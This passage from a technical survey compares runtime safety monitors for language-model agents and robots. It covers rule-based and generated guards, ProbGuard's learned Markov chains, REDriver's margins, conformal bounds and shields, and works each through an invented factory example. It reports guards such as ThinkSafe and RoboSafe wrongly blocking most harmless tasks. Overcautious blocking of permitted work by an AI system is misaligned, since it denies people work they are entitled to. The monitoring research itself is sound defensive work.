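| Guard | Dangerous tasks carried out | Correct refusals | Safe plans on long tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
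|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.11% | 2.33% | 10.00% | 96.22% |
| AgentSpec | 66.22% | 25.33% | 9.33% | 91.22% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.56% | 86.67% | 6.00% | 24.11% |
| RoboSafe | 4.78% | 89.89% | 36.67% | 89.00% |

On long tasks, ThinkSafe blocks so many ordinary steps that agents produce fewer safe plans than they do without a guard.

RoboSafe's result on long tasks is the most relevant to hazards that depend on time, but it is much weaker than the others. The share of safe plans more than triples, but only to 37%, which is far below what a factory would need. The share is low partly because the agents rarely manage these tasks at all.

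An independent test also casts doubt on the last column. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several guards on 300 harmless tasks from SafeAgentBench, again with GPT-4o as the agent. RoboSafe wrongly stopped 91% of the tasks, and the agent completed only 11%. With AgentSpec, the agent completed 64%, compared with 65% with no guard. RoboSafe received only text in this test, though its developers designed it to use camera images, and this may explain much of the difference. If so, the quality of generated rules depends heavily on what the model receives. In both studies, hand-written rules rarely interfered with harmless work.

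The two studies also give conflicting figures for speed. RoboSafe reports a runtime of 0.15 seconds with the guard and 0.13 without it, while Wang, Wang and colleagues measured 22.8 seconds of guard time per task. RoboSafe's figure probably leaves out the time the model takes to write the predicates, since a call to a large model takes much longer than the 0.02-second difference. The scene may change before the model finishes writing a predicate.

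### Where generated rules fall short

RoboSafe's temporal rules come from the instruction, so they cover only dangers that the model can infer before the task begins, and each rule activates only when the agent takes a matching action. Suppose the factory's agent receives the instruction "restart machine 7 after the repair". The model might well infer that someone must report the area clear before the agent energises the machine. If a technician steps back in after the report, her movement triggers no rule because it is not the agent's action, and the prerequisite still counts as met. The forward check might detect her, but only if she is visible in the image.

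RoboSafe also sets deadlines for its obligations in steps rather than minutes, so an agent whose next step is a long errand can leave the stove on for an hour without breaking the rule.

A more basic limit is that the model may write a predicate that checks for the wrong danger. The Python interpreter runs the predicate exactly as written, which removes one source of error, but nothing proves that the predicate is the right one. RoboSafe's memory could make this worse. It accepts a predicate if the code runs without an error, so a faulty check can guide later tasks.

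Mathematical guarantees for generated rules have the same gap. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe CORE, in which a vision-language model infers from the camera image where a robot may go. If it sees a wet-floor sign, for example, it marks the area around the sign as unsafe, and a controller keeps the robot out. Ravichandran and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of entering an unsafe area, but the bound depends on the system recognising each such area before the robot enters it. It also depends on an estimate of how often the system detects unsafe areas, and someone still has to measure that rate.

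### The case against predicates written by hand

Supporters of generated rules argue that experts can't keep up with the number of possible dangers. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a "combinatorial explosion" in rooms full of objects. For example, a robot with 17 skills in a kitchen with 50 objects faces 41,650 combinations of a skill, a target and one other object that might make the action dangerous. A guard based on predicates also needs a reliable description of every relevant object, including whether a bowl is metal or ceramic.

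HomeGuard is a vision-language model that uses no explicit rules. Given a photograph and an instruction, it marks the objects the robot will handle and any others that could create a danger, then judges whether the task is safe. Lu and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 scenes and tested it on 784 new images. Many of the training scenes came in pairs that differed only in the hazard, such as a microwave with a metal bowl inside and the same microwave with a ceramic one.

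| Guard | Dangers flagged | Dangers explained correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGuard (8 billion parameters) | 91.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 61.0% | 25.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.7% | 36.7% | 28.4% |
| ThinkSafe | 44.3% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

On images from SafeAgentBench, which look quite different from the training photographs, HomeGuard flagged 81% of the dangers and raised false alarms on 31% of the safe tasks. AgentSpec flagged 62% and raised false alarms on 42%. But Lu and colleagues ran AgentSpec on top of a vision-language model, and its false-alarm rate was more than ten times the 3.4% that Wang, Wang and colleagues measured. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about carefully written rules.

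HomeGuard also takes about ten seconds for each judgement and covers only static hazards in single images. Lu and colleagues leave dangers from moving people, such as a technician stepping back into a machine, to future work.

An expert also needs fewer rules than there are combinations, because one rule can cover a whole class of objects, as AgentSpec's spill rule did for 96 tasks. The stronger reply is that people can inspect and test explicit rules. If the conveyor in the factory causes a near miss, an engineer can add a rule that machine 8 must also be clear before the agent energises machine 7. She can then replay the trace to confirm that the monitor would have blocked the command. With HomeGuard, she would have to retrain the model, and a correct answer on that image would not guarantee a correct answer when the lighting changed.

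Generated rules can have some of the same advantages if the model writes them before the task rather than during it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun designed AgentSpec so that users can review and approve rules that a model has drafted. A model could use a plan of the factory to propose a rule about the conveyor, and an engineer could test the rule on a few traces before anyone was at risk of injury.

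## Predicting a violation before it happens

Suppose the machine in the invented factory takes ten seconds to stop after someone cuts the power, and a new rule, G ¬(running ∧ inside), says that the machine must never run while someone is inside. A monitor built from this formula can report a violation only once both propositions are true. Even if the power is cut at that moment, the machine keeps turning for ten more seconds with a person inside it.

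A gate on "energise" doesn't prevent this, because someone can walk in after the machine has started. To protect that person, the monitor has to cut the power ten seconds before they enter. At that point nobody has broken the rule, and perhaps nobody will.

One solution is to build the stopping time into the rule and stop the machine whenever anyone is within ten seconds' walk, about 14 metres. But in a busy factory, the machine would hardly ever run. A predictive monitor is meant to stop the machine less often by estimating which people nearby are likely to enter.

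### Horizon, threshold, warning time and false alarms

Alamdari and colleagues define a predictive monitor as a program that takes the history so far, h, and estimates the probability of some pattern of verdicts over the next k steps. If the pattern is "a violation occurs", the estimate is

r(h, k) = Pr(violation now or within the next k steps, given h)

The number k is the horizon. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk r reaches a threshold the operator chooses. Some systems instead set the threshold on the chance of staying safe. In those systems, a threshold of 0.7 triggers an alarm when the risk exceeds 30%, and a higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

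Two measurements show whether the alarms are useful. The warning time is the time between the first alarm and the violation. It has to be long enough to compute the risk, act on the alarm and stop the machine. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe traces on which the monitor raised an alarm. Researchers have to measure both on runs where nobody acts on the alarm, because a successful intervention prevents the violation that would have shown the alarm was right.

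### A chain small enough to work by hand

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the next state depends only on the present one. In the invented factory, the states are "clear" (nobody is near the machine, whether or not anyone has reported it), "approaching" and "inside". From "clear", someone starts approaching with probability 0.05 per step. From "approaching", the person enters with probability 0.4 or turns back with probability 0.6.

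Let c(k) and a(k) be the chances that someone enters within k steps, starting from "clear" and "approaching". Both are 0 for k = 0, and after that

c(k) = 0.95 · c(k−1) + 0.05 · a(k−1)

a(k) = 0.6 · c(k−1) + 0.4

| Horizon | Risk from "clear" | Risk from "approaching" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 0.400 |
| 2 steps | 0.020 | 0.400 |
| 3 steps | 0.039 | 0.412 |
| 10 steps | 0.162 | 0.487 |
| 100 steps | 0.856 | 0.912 |
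| Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

Dropping the step numbers from the equations gives the last row. The first equation then gives c = a, and the second gives a = 0.6a + 0.4, so a and c are both 1. This means someone will eventually walk in if the machine runs forever.

With a horizon of three steps and an alarm threshold of 10% risk, the monitor raises an alarm only when someone is approaching. With a horizon of ten steps and the same threshold, it raises an alarm all the time, because even an empty floor carries a 16% risk. With no limit on the horizon, the risk is the same whether the floor is empty or someone is approaching, so the estimate is useless for deciding when to act.

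Even with the three-step monitor, 59% of alarms are false, meaning that nobody enters within three steps. The probabilities in this example are exactly right, so more data would not reduce that figure. The monitor would need another observation that separates the people who enter from those who turn back, such as whether the person is carrying tools.

The alarm also comes only one step before a person enters, because someone who is approaching either enters or turns back at the next step. If a step lasts five seconds, the machine needs two steps to stop, so the monitor would have to stop it while the floor was still empty. An empty floor always looks the same to this monitor, so the machine would never run.

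### How ProbGuard estimates the risk

Wang and Wei developed ProbGuard with Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun. It learns a chain like this from recordings of an agent and uses the chain while the agent works.

1. An expert chooses predicates that matter for safety. For the stove rule, they are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of true and false values is one state of the chain.
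2. ProbGuard converts recorded runs into sequences of these states and counts the moves between them. In the paper's example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so that move has a probability of 16.85%.
3. If the rule has a deadline, ProbGuard joins the chain to a small automaton that counts down to it.
4. At each decision, a program called PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from the current one.
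5. If this probability is below the threshold, ProbGuard intervenes.

Recordings may lack a move that is rare but possible. For household agents, ProbGuard therefore adds one imaginary observation of every move that the expert has not ruled out. If n(i) is the number of recorded moves out of state i, n(i, j) the number that went to state j, and m(i) the number of possible moves out of i, the estimate is

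P(i → j) = (n(i, j) + 1) / (n(i) + m(i))

For instance, if the agent was in a state 30 times and never made one of its three possible moves, that move gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%, instead of zero.

The automaton in step 3 is necessary because a state such as "red light ahead, car moving" doesn't include how long the car has been moving since the light came into range. One of the paper's traffic rules is G((red ∧ close) → F[0,2] stopped), so a car that is close to a red light must stop within two steps of 0.1 seconds each. The automaton starts idle and begins counting when the condition arises:

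| Step | Situation | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red light, close, car moving | 2 steps left |
| 1 | Car moving | 1 step left |
| 2 | Car moving | 0 steps left |
| 3 | Car moving | violation |

If the car stops during the countdown, the automaton returns to idle. As published, it also accepts a stop at step 3, one step after the deadline. This error matters little here because a step lasts a tenth of a second, but it would matter if each step lasted a minute.

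Each state of the joined chain pairs a traffic situation with a count. To predict whether the car will meet its deadline, PRISM can check whether the chain will reach the violation state. Joining makes the chain larger, because a deadline of K steps needs K + 3 automaton states. With a 100-step deadline, 8 traffic states can become 824 joined states.

ProbGuard's basic query has no time limit, although the method also allows queries with one. A query without a time limit works only if the chain can end safely, for example when the agent finishes its task. Otherwise the risk may reach 1 from every state, as it did in the factory.

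### Warning times on the road

Wang and Wei first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and uses no language model. They recorded 30 runs in each of seven simulated scenarios that lead to violations and ran the monitor on safe traces from six other kinds of traffic situation. The table gives the average warning time in seconds at three thresholds for the probability of staying safe.

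| Violation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, scenario 2 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Collision, scenario 3 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Red light, scenario 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, scenario 5 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, scenario 6 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **Safe traces flagged** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

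ProbGuard gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, at the threshold where it also flagged every safe trace. An alarm that is always on would also precede every violation, so neither the warning time nor the 100% detection rate at that threshold is evidence that the monitor can tell dangerous driving from safe driving.

At 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms, and three of the seven warnings still came more than 12 seconds ahead. That is a good result for a monitor trained on so few runs. But in three other scenarios, the warning came less than a second ahead. ProbGuard takes about 0.1 seconds to calculate the risk, so with a warning of 0.01 seconds, the violation happens before the calculation finishes. Wang and Wei suggest running the check only every 0.5 to 1 second to save computation. At that interval, the monitor could easily miss the 0.34-second warning too.

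They attribute the false alarms mainly to the strictness of the higher thresholds, and partly to errors in the learned chain. The choice of recordings may also have contributed, since the chains came from scenarios chosen because they produce violations and so probably overestimate the danger in ordinary traffic. Recording more everyday driving might allow a stricter threshold without so many false alarms.

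### Halting the agent or warning it

The second test used household tasks from SafeAgentBench, with an agent built on GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt. The warning contained the rule at risk, the current state and the move that made a violation likely, but the agent could ignore it.

| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
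|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest halting monitor prevents nearly all unsafe runs, but about 87% of runs end with neither an accident nor a finished task. These include most of the runs in which the agent would have completed the task safely. Warning the agent at the same threshold instead of halting it keeps most of the completed tasks, but leaves more than five times as many unsafe runs.

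The right threshold therefore depends on what the monitor does after an alarm. Let c be the loss from halting and L the loss from a violation, and suppose halting always prevents the violation. Halting is then worthwhile when r · L > c, or r > c/L. A warning in a prompt causes almost no disruption, so it makes sense even at a low risk. Halting a delivery robot is more disruptive, so it should require a higher risk. For the factory machine, c is a few minutes of production and L is a life, so c/L is tiny, and the monitor should stop the machine at risks far below the 4% risk when the floor is empty. A probability estimate is little help here. A fence, or a door that cuts the power when it opens, would protect people better and let the machine run.

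The milder responses are more useful in the factory when they come first. For example, the monitor could sound a horn as soon as someone approaches, which might change the probability that they enter.

### Thirty recordings and a short memory

Wang and Wei calculated how many recordings they would need to be 95% confident that an estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The number ranged from 530 to about 100,000 for the household chains, depending on the task, and from 185 to 1,016 for the driving chains. Wang and Wei used 30 for each. A dangerous move that occurs in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of never appearing in 30 runs (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

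In the driving tests, ProbGuard drops the imaginary observations, so such a move would get a probability of zero. It drops them because they would make the required number of recordings impractically large. The car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and in such a chain, small errors in the probabilities of rare moves cause large errors in the final risk estimate.

Even with enough recordings, an error of 0.1 is large near a strict threshold. If the estimated chance of staying safe is 0.9, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0.

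The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states. In the factory, a technician who has just left her wrench in the machine and a visitor looking for the exit could both be "approaching", but the technician is much more likely to enter. The chain gives both the same risk, which is the average over everyone who has approached before. More recordings would not correct this. An engineer could add a predicate for "has just worked on this machine", just as the countdown automaton adds a memory of time. But each new predicate can double the number of states, which leaves fewer recordings for each state.

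The chain is also specific to the agent that produced the recordings. ProbGuard doesn't update it during use, so an operator who switches to a new language model needs new recordings.

### Sampling the agent's next steps

A monitor can also predict violations by asking a language-model agent what it would do next. Alamdari and colleagues extended TRAC, the progression-based monitor from their auditing study, to do this. Before each action, the extended version has the agent write several possible continuations, checks each against the rules, and uses the share that end in a violation as its estimate of the risk. This method requires no earlier recordings, and its estimates reflect the current agent even after a change of model.

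When the risk reaches the threshold, the monitor responds in one of three ways:

- It draws five possible outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the part of the rule that still has to hold to the agent's prompt, in plain English.
- It takes the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues tested these responses with a horizon of three steps, in the truck, cooking and science environments from their auditing study. The agents already received the rules at every step. Across 40 runs per method, at least one of the three responses reduced violations for each combination of model and environment, and the agents' task scores did not fall significantly. The most effective response varied, so a developer would have to test all three on their own agent.

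Sampling is imprecise for rare events and takes a lot of compute. If a monitor draws five continuations, a violation with a 10% chance will appear in none of them 59% of the time. Five continuations of three steps each require 15 extra outputs from the model for every action.

A more serious limit for the factory is that the samples include only changes the agent itself causes, because the published algorithm gives the agent empty inputs during the imagined steps. The method can predict that an agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, but not that a technician will step back into a machine. A simulator that supplied realistic inputs would help, but someone would have to build it and check its accuracy.

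### Measuring the distance to a violation

If a rule concerns quantities such as speed and distance, a monitor can measure how close the agent is to breaking it. Signal temporal logic is a version of temporal logic whose propositions compare numbers, such as speed < 90. Besides being true or false, each formula has a robustness value ρ, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it does not. For speed < 90, ρ is 90 minus the speed. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. If a car must always stay under 90 km/h and the highest speed it reaches is 85 km/h, ρ is 5.

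*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses these margins to correct Apollo's driving. Apollo plans its path several seconds ahead and predicts where other road users will be. REDriver calculates the plan's margin and changes the plan if the margin falls below a threshold.

In one example, a car is heading for a traffic light that will turn red. The margin is 42 at the start of the plan and falls to 28.66, 17.17 and then 6.15 after six seconds, below the threshold of 10. REDriver calculates which planned quantity would raise the margin fastest, in this case the distance to the stop line. Each metre of distance adds about 0.5 to the margin, so REDriver moves the planned position back by (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 metres. The car then brakes earlier, without any change to Apollo's own code.

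Sun and colleagues tested REDriver at three simulated junctions where Apollo often breaks the traffic-light law. The table shows how many of 100 runs complied.

| Threshold | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| 0 | 73 | 26 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 88 | 53 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 96 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 35 | 43 |

A moderate threshold helps a great deal at the first two junctions, but at the T-junction, heavy traffic often triggers Apollo's emergency stop, which overrides the corrected plan. The drop between 0.9 and 1.0 occurs because many legal plans have a margin of exactly 1, so REDriver starts to correct them too at a threshold of 1.0. The share of plans it changed rose from 4–8% to 17–52%, and the unnecessary corrections caused new violations. False alarms can therefore reduce safety as well as productivity when the monitor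 acts on them.

Wang and Wei criticise the margins because they mix units. A margin of 0.8 may mean 0.8 metres in one rule and 0.8 metres per second in another, so no single threshold suits every rule, whereas a probability means the same thing in all of them. In their comparison, REDriver gave no advance warning in three of the seven scenarios at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8. ProbGuard, at its threshold of 0.3, gave more warning time in most scenarios, but in scenario 3 it gave 0.34 seconds and REDriver gave 0.58 at 0.8. Wang and Wei report false alarms only for ProbGuard, so the comparison doesn't establish which monitor better balances early warnings against false alarms. REDriver is much faster, averaging under 2.5 milliseconds per check.

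Margins suit robots and vehicles better than software agents. A refund either has an approval or doesn't, so there is no margin to measure. The usefulness of a margin also depends on how accurate the prediction is. Six metres is plenty if Apollo's predictions are usually off by one metre, but far too little if they are usually off by ten.

### Putting a bound on the prediction error

Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide how large a margin needs to be. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to rules in signal temporal logic. The method works with any program that predicts how a run will continue.

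1. Record K calibration runs that the predictor did not learn from.
2. For each run, calculate the error R = predicted margin − actual margin. A positive error means the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ, such as 0.05.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and let C be the one in position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. During a new run, treat the rule as safe only if the predicted margin is greater than C.

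The guarantee is

Pr(actual margin ≥ predicted margin − C) ≥ 1 − δ

So for δ = 0.05, at most 5% of all runs will break the rule after the monitor declares them safe. If the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 errors. With 200 calibration runs, C is the 191st smallest calibration error, and the new error has at least a 95% chance of being among the 191 smallest of all 201. This holds even if the predictor is inaccurate or the agent doesn't behave like a Markov chain. A bad predictor produces a large C, and so more false alarms.

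In the invented factory, suppose nobody may come within one metre of the running machine, and C is 1.8 metres. If the monitor predicts that a passer-by will come no closer than 3.5 metres, the predicted margin is 2.5 metres, which is more than C, so the machine can keep running. If the predicted closest distance is 2.5 metres, the margin is 1.5 metres, which is less than C, so the machine has to stop, though the person will probably pass safely.

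Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 aircraft that must not drop below a set altitude in the next two seconds. With a target of 95%, the error stayed within C in 96 of 100 test runs. For a simulated car staying in its lane, it stayed within C in 95 of 100 runs with each of two controllers.

The method needs at least 19 recorded runs for a 95% guarantee and 999 for a 99.9% guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues also describe a version that bounds the error at each future step separately, to show which part of a rule is at risk. This version divides the allowed failure probability, δ, among the steps, so a 95% guarantee over 200 steps needs 3,999 runs.

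The guarantee is an average over all runs. Suppose nobody approaches the machine in 90% of runs, and the bound always holds in those. The bound could then fail in half of the remaining runs, the only ones where anybody is in danger, and still hold in 95% of runs overall. An engineer can calibrate separately on runs where someone approaches, but these are rarer, so they take longer to collect.

The guarantee also covers only a single prediction at a fixed time. A monitor that makes a new prediction every second has many chances to be wrong during a shift, so the probability of at least one failure can be much higher than 5%.

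### When conditions change

The argument about positions fails if the new run comes from different conditions, because its error may be more likely to land near the top of the list. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* that a small change can be enough. They calibrated a monitor on 2,000 simulated flights with random noise in the altitude, then tested it on flights where the standard deviation of the noise was 3.5 feet instead of 3. The ordinary method fell short of its 80% target.

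Their remedy is to assume a limit ε on how much conditions can change, and choose a larger C. One way to measure the change is total variation, the most that any event's probability differs between the old and new conditions. With this measure, the method takes C from about position 1 − δ + ε in the sorted list instead of 1 − δ. In the flight example, δ was 0.2 and ε was 0.142, so C moved from the 80th percentile of the errors to about the 94th, and the monitor reached its target.

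If ε is as large as δ, the required position is at or beyond the end of the list, and the method cannot produce a finite bound. Suppose the factory moves a walkway, and in 6% of runs people now take a route that nobody took before. The total variation is then at least 0.06, so the old recordings can no longer support a 95% guarantee, however many there are.

Someone also has to know ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it in a robot-arm experiment by comparing 800 runs from each set of conditions, but an operator with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those directly. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less new data. It uses a small set of runs from the new conditions to estimate which old runs are similar, and gives those more weight. This works only if some of the old runs resemble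 the new ones, so it wouldn't help with the new walkway. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor with widened bounds that hands control to a safety override when the worst margin within those bounds turns negative.

Conditions change often for software agents, because a new model, prompt or tool can alter an agent's behaviour overnight. After such a change, the operator should treat the old error bounds as unproven and use a stricter fixed rule while collecting new runs. In the factory, that could be the rule that stops the machine whenever anyone is within 14 metres. Like a shield, which is designed for the worst case its model allows, this rule depends on how fast people can walk, not on how often they have turned back.

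## Shields that allow only actions with a safe continuation

To build a shield, an engineer models how the machine responds to commands and what people could do, such as how fast they could reach it. The engineer uses this model to compute in advance every situation from which the agent can still keep people safe. The shield then permits only actions that keep the agent within those situations.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues developed the method in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for hardware designs that are too complex to verify completely. One of their examples is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two lights must never be green at the same time, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield sits between the controller and the lights and changes the controller's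 output only when necessary to enforce these rules. Bloem and colleagues require minimum interference as well as correctness because a shield that kept both lights red forever would satisfy all three rules but let no traffic cross.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to agents that learn by trial and error and added a model of the agent's surroundings.

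### Solving a game backwards

Both papers treat safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The environment is not really hostile, but a strategy that beats a hostile opponent also works against a careless one. The engineer computes the shield as follows:

1. List the possible states, the agent's actions and the environment's possible responses.
2. Remove the unsafe states.
3. Remove every state in which each available action could lead, after some response, to a state already removed.
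4. Repeat step 3 until nothing more disappears. The remaining states are the winning region.
5. In each remaining state, permit the actions that lead to the winning region after every possible response.

In symbols, let δ(s, a, e) be the state that follows s when the agent does a and the environment responds with e. If W₀ is the set of safe states, then

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : ∃a ∀e δ(s, a, e) ∈ Wᵢ}

Here ∃a means "for some action" and ∀e means "for every response". With finitely many states, the sets eventually stop shrinking, and the last one is the winning region W.

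### Starting a machine with someone nearby

In the invented factory, suppose a person can move at most one step closer to the machine per clock tick, and distance 0 means the person is inside it. If the agent starts the machine, it is running one tick later. After a stop order, the machine moves for one more tick. A state consists of the person's distance and whether the machine is off, running or stopping.

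| Round | States removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance 0, running or stopping | Someone is inside a moving machine |
| 2 | Distance 1, running | The machine will still be moving at the next tick, even after a stop order, and the person could be inside by then |
| 3 | None | At distance 2, a stop order is still in time |

These are the permitted actions, next to a rule that checks only whether anyone is inside now:

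| Distance | May the agent start the machine? | If it is already running | Start allowed by "nobody is inside now"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | already unsafe | no |
| 1 | no | too late to guarantee safety | yes |
| 2 | no | must stop | yes |
| 3 or more | yes | may keep running | yes |

Looking one tick ahead is not enough when the person is at distance 2. If the agent starts the machine then and the person walks towards it, one tick later the machine is running and the person is at distance 1. Nobody is inside yet, but a stop order no longer helps, because the person can step in during the machine's last tick of movement.

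The length of a tick also affects how far away people must be before the agent can start the machine. The factory's machine takes ten seconds to stop, so one tick could be ten seconds, and one step would be the 14 metres that people walk in that time. The agent could then start the machine only when nobody is closer than 42 metres. With one-second ticks, the machine moves for ten ticks after a stop order, and the same calculation gives a minimum distance of 12 steps, or about 17 metres. Shorter ticks give the agent more freedom, but the model then has more states.

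Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because six more litres could fill the tank before the valve may close.

### Filtering the options or correcting the choice

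Alshiekh and colleagues describe two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of permitted actions to pick from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

Both can come from the same calculation. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) gives the second in terms of the first. If ξ(w) is the set of actions permitted after history w, and the agent proposes a, the shield returns:

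- {a}, if a ∈ ξ(w)
- ξ(w), otherwise.

For a language-model agent, the shield could filter actions by offering only the tools that are currently permitted. But that list may be out of date if the model takes several ticks to decide, so the shield should still check the chosen action.

A shield that corrects the agent's choice works with an agent that nobody can retrain, but someone has to decide what replaces an unsafe action. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the replacement can be any safe action fixed in advance. This is fine when the choice is between running and stopping a machine, but an arbitrary safe tool call would puzzle a customer who asked for a refund. They also let the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can take the first safe one.

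If the shield is active during training, it has to stay on afterwards, because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe choices that the shield always corrects.

Bloem and colleagues' shield has no information about which output the traffic-light controller was meant to produce, so after correcting an error, it keeps track of every output that might have been meant. It may change outputs for at most k steps before it has to follow the controller again. If the controller makes a second error in that time, the shield goes into a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its interference.

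### How large a model can get

The published examples are small, and computers solve them quickly. The table gives times from the two papers.

| Example | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|
| Traffic lights | a fraction of a second |
| Water tank, 602 game states | under 1 second |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid with bombs | 2 seconds |
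| Simulated car that must not hit walls | 2 seconds |

These are one-off costs. Once the engineer has the solution, a shield this small can look up the permitted actions almost instantly.

According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), building and solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts, so thirty independent yes-or-no facts give about a billion states. The method of Bloem and colleagues has an even steeper worst case, because tracking every possible intention adds a factor of 2^(2R), where R is the number of combined states in the rules. Three rules with four states each can give R = 64, and so a factor of 2^128, which is far more than any computer could handle.

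Simplifying the model often helps more than using a faster computer. Suppose five people can each be at any of 21 distances from the machine, which makes about four million combinations. If each person moves at most one step per tick, the distance to the nearest person also falls by at most one step per tick. The shield can therefore track only that distance and permit exactly the same starts as if it tracked all five.

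Many shields also accept only true-or-false propositions, which makes rules about amounts and names awkward to express. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez et al.) extends the method to rules about richer data, such as numbers.

### Allowing a small risk

A worst-case shield gives a likely danger and a very unlikely one the same weight. A probabilistic shield instead uses a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain whose probabilities depend on the agent's action. This process leaves the choice of action open, whereas ProbGuard's learned chains depend on the agent behaving as it did in the past. The shield can therefore calculate the lowest risk the agent could achieve after each action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) covers shields for both games and Markov decision processes.

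In the factory, suppose a person near the machine steps closer with probability 0.1 per tick and otherwise stands still. If the agent starts the machine and then orders a stop at the best moment, the risks are:

| Distance at the start | Calculation | Chance of injury |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 × 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 | 19% |

A shield that tolerated a 1% risk per action would permit the start at distance 2, but after 100 such starts, the chance of at least one injury would be 63%. An operator therefore has to limit the risk over the machine's whole working life, not per action. The problems of prediction also return, because someone has to estimate the probabilities, and they may change.

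Probabilities are more useful when every option carries some risk. If the machine is already running with someone at distance 1, a worst-case shield has no action to permit. A probabilistic shield can still choose the stop order, which carries a 10% risk, over running for another tick and then stopping, which carries a 19% risk.

### Keeping a backup ready

An engineer can avoid solving the whole game by providing a backup controller, a simple program that brings the system to safety and keeps it there. Before each action, the shield checks whether the backup could still do this from every state the action might lead to. The agent may go ahead if the check passes; otherwise the backup takes over. The backup will succeed because the previous check already covered the current state.

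The obvious backup for the factory machine is to order a stop and leave the power off. To test a start at distance 3, the shield checks what happens if the person steps to distance 2 and the backup orders a stop. The machine stops before anyone can be inside, so the shield permits the start. The same test fails at distance 2. These results match the solution of the full game, but the shield doesn't need a table of states.

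A backup can make a shield more cautious than necessary. Suppose the factory installs a barrier that the agent can close instantly. The full game would permit a start at distance 2, because the agent could close the barrier if the person approached. A shield whose backup only stops the machine would still block that start.

For software agents, the safe continuation can sometimes be an undo function. A shield could let an agent change a database only while there is a tested snapshot that the agent cannot delete. This works for data that can be restored, but not for an email that has reached its recipient.

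### When no safe action is left

A shield's guarantee applies only if the system starts in the winning region. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls it "hopeless" to ensure safe behaviour from any other state. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that at least one permitted action always remains if the system starts inside the region and the world behaves as the model assumes.

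People sometimes move faster than the model assumes. Suppose the machine is running with someone at distance 3, and the shield lets it continue. The person then runs two steps in one tick and is now at distance 1, where a stop order may come too late. If the model had allowed for two steps per tick, the agent could have started the machine only at distance 5 or more, and would have had to stop it at distance 4.

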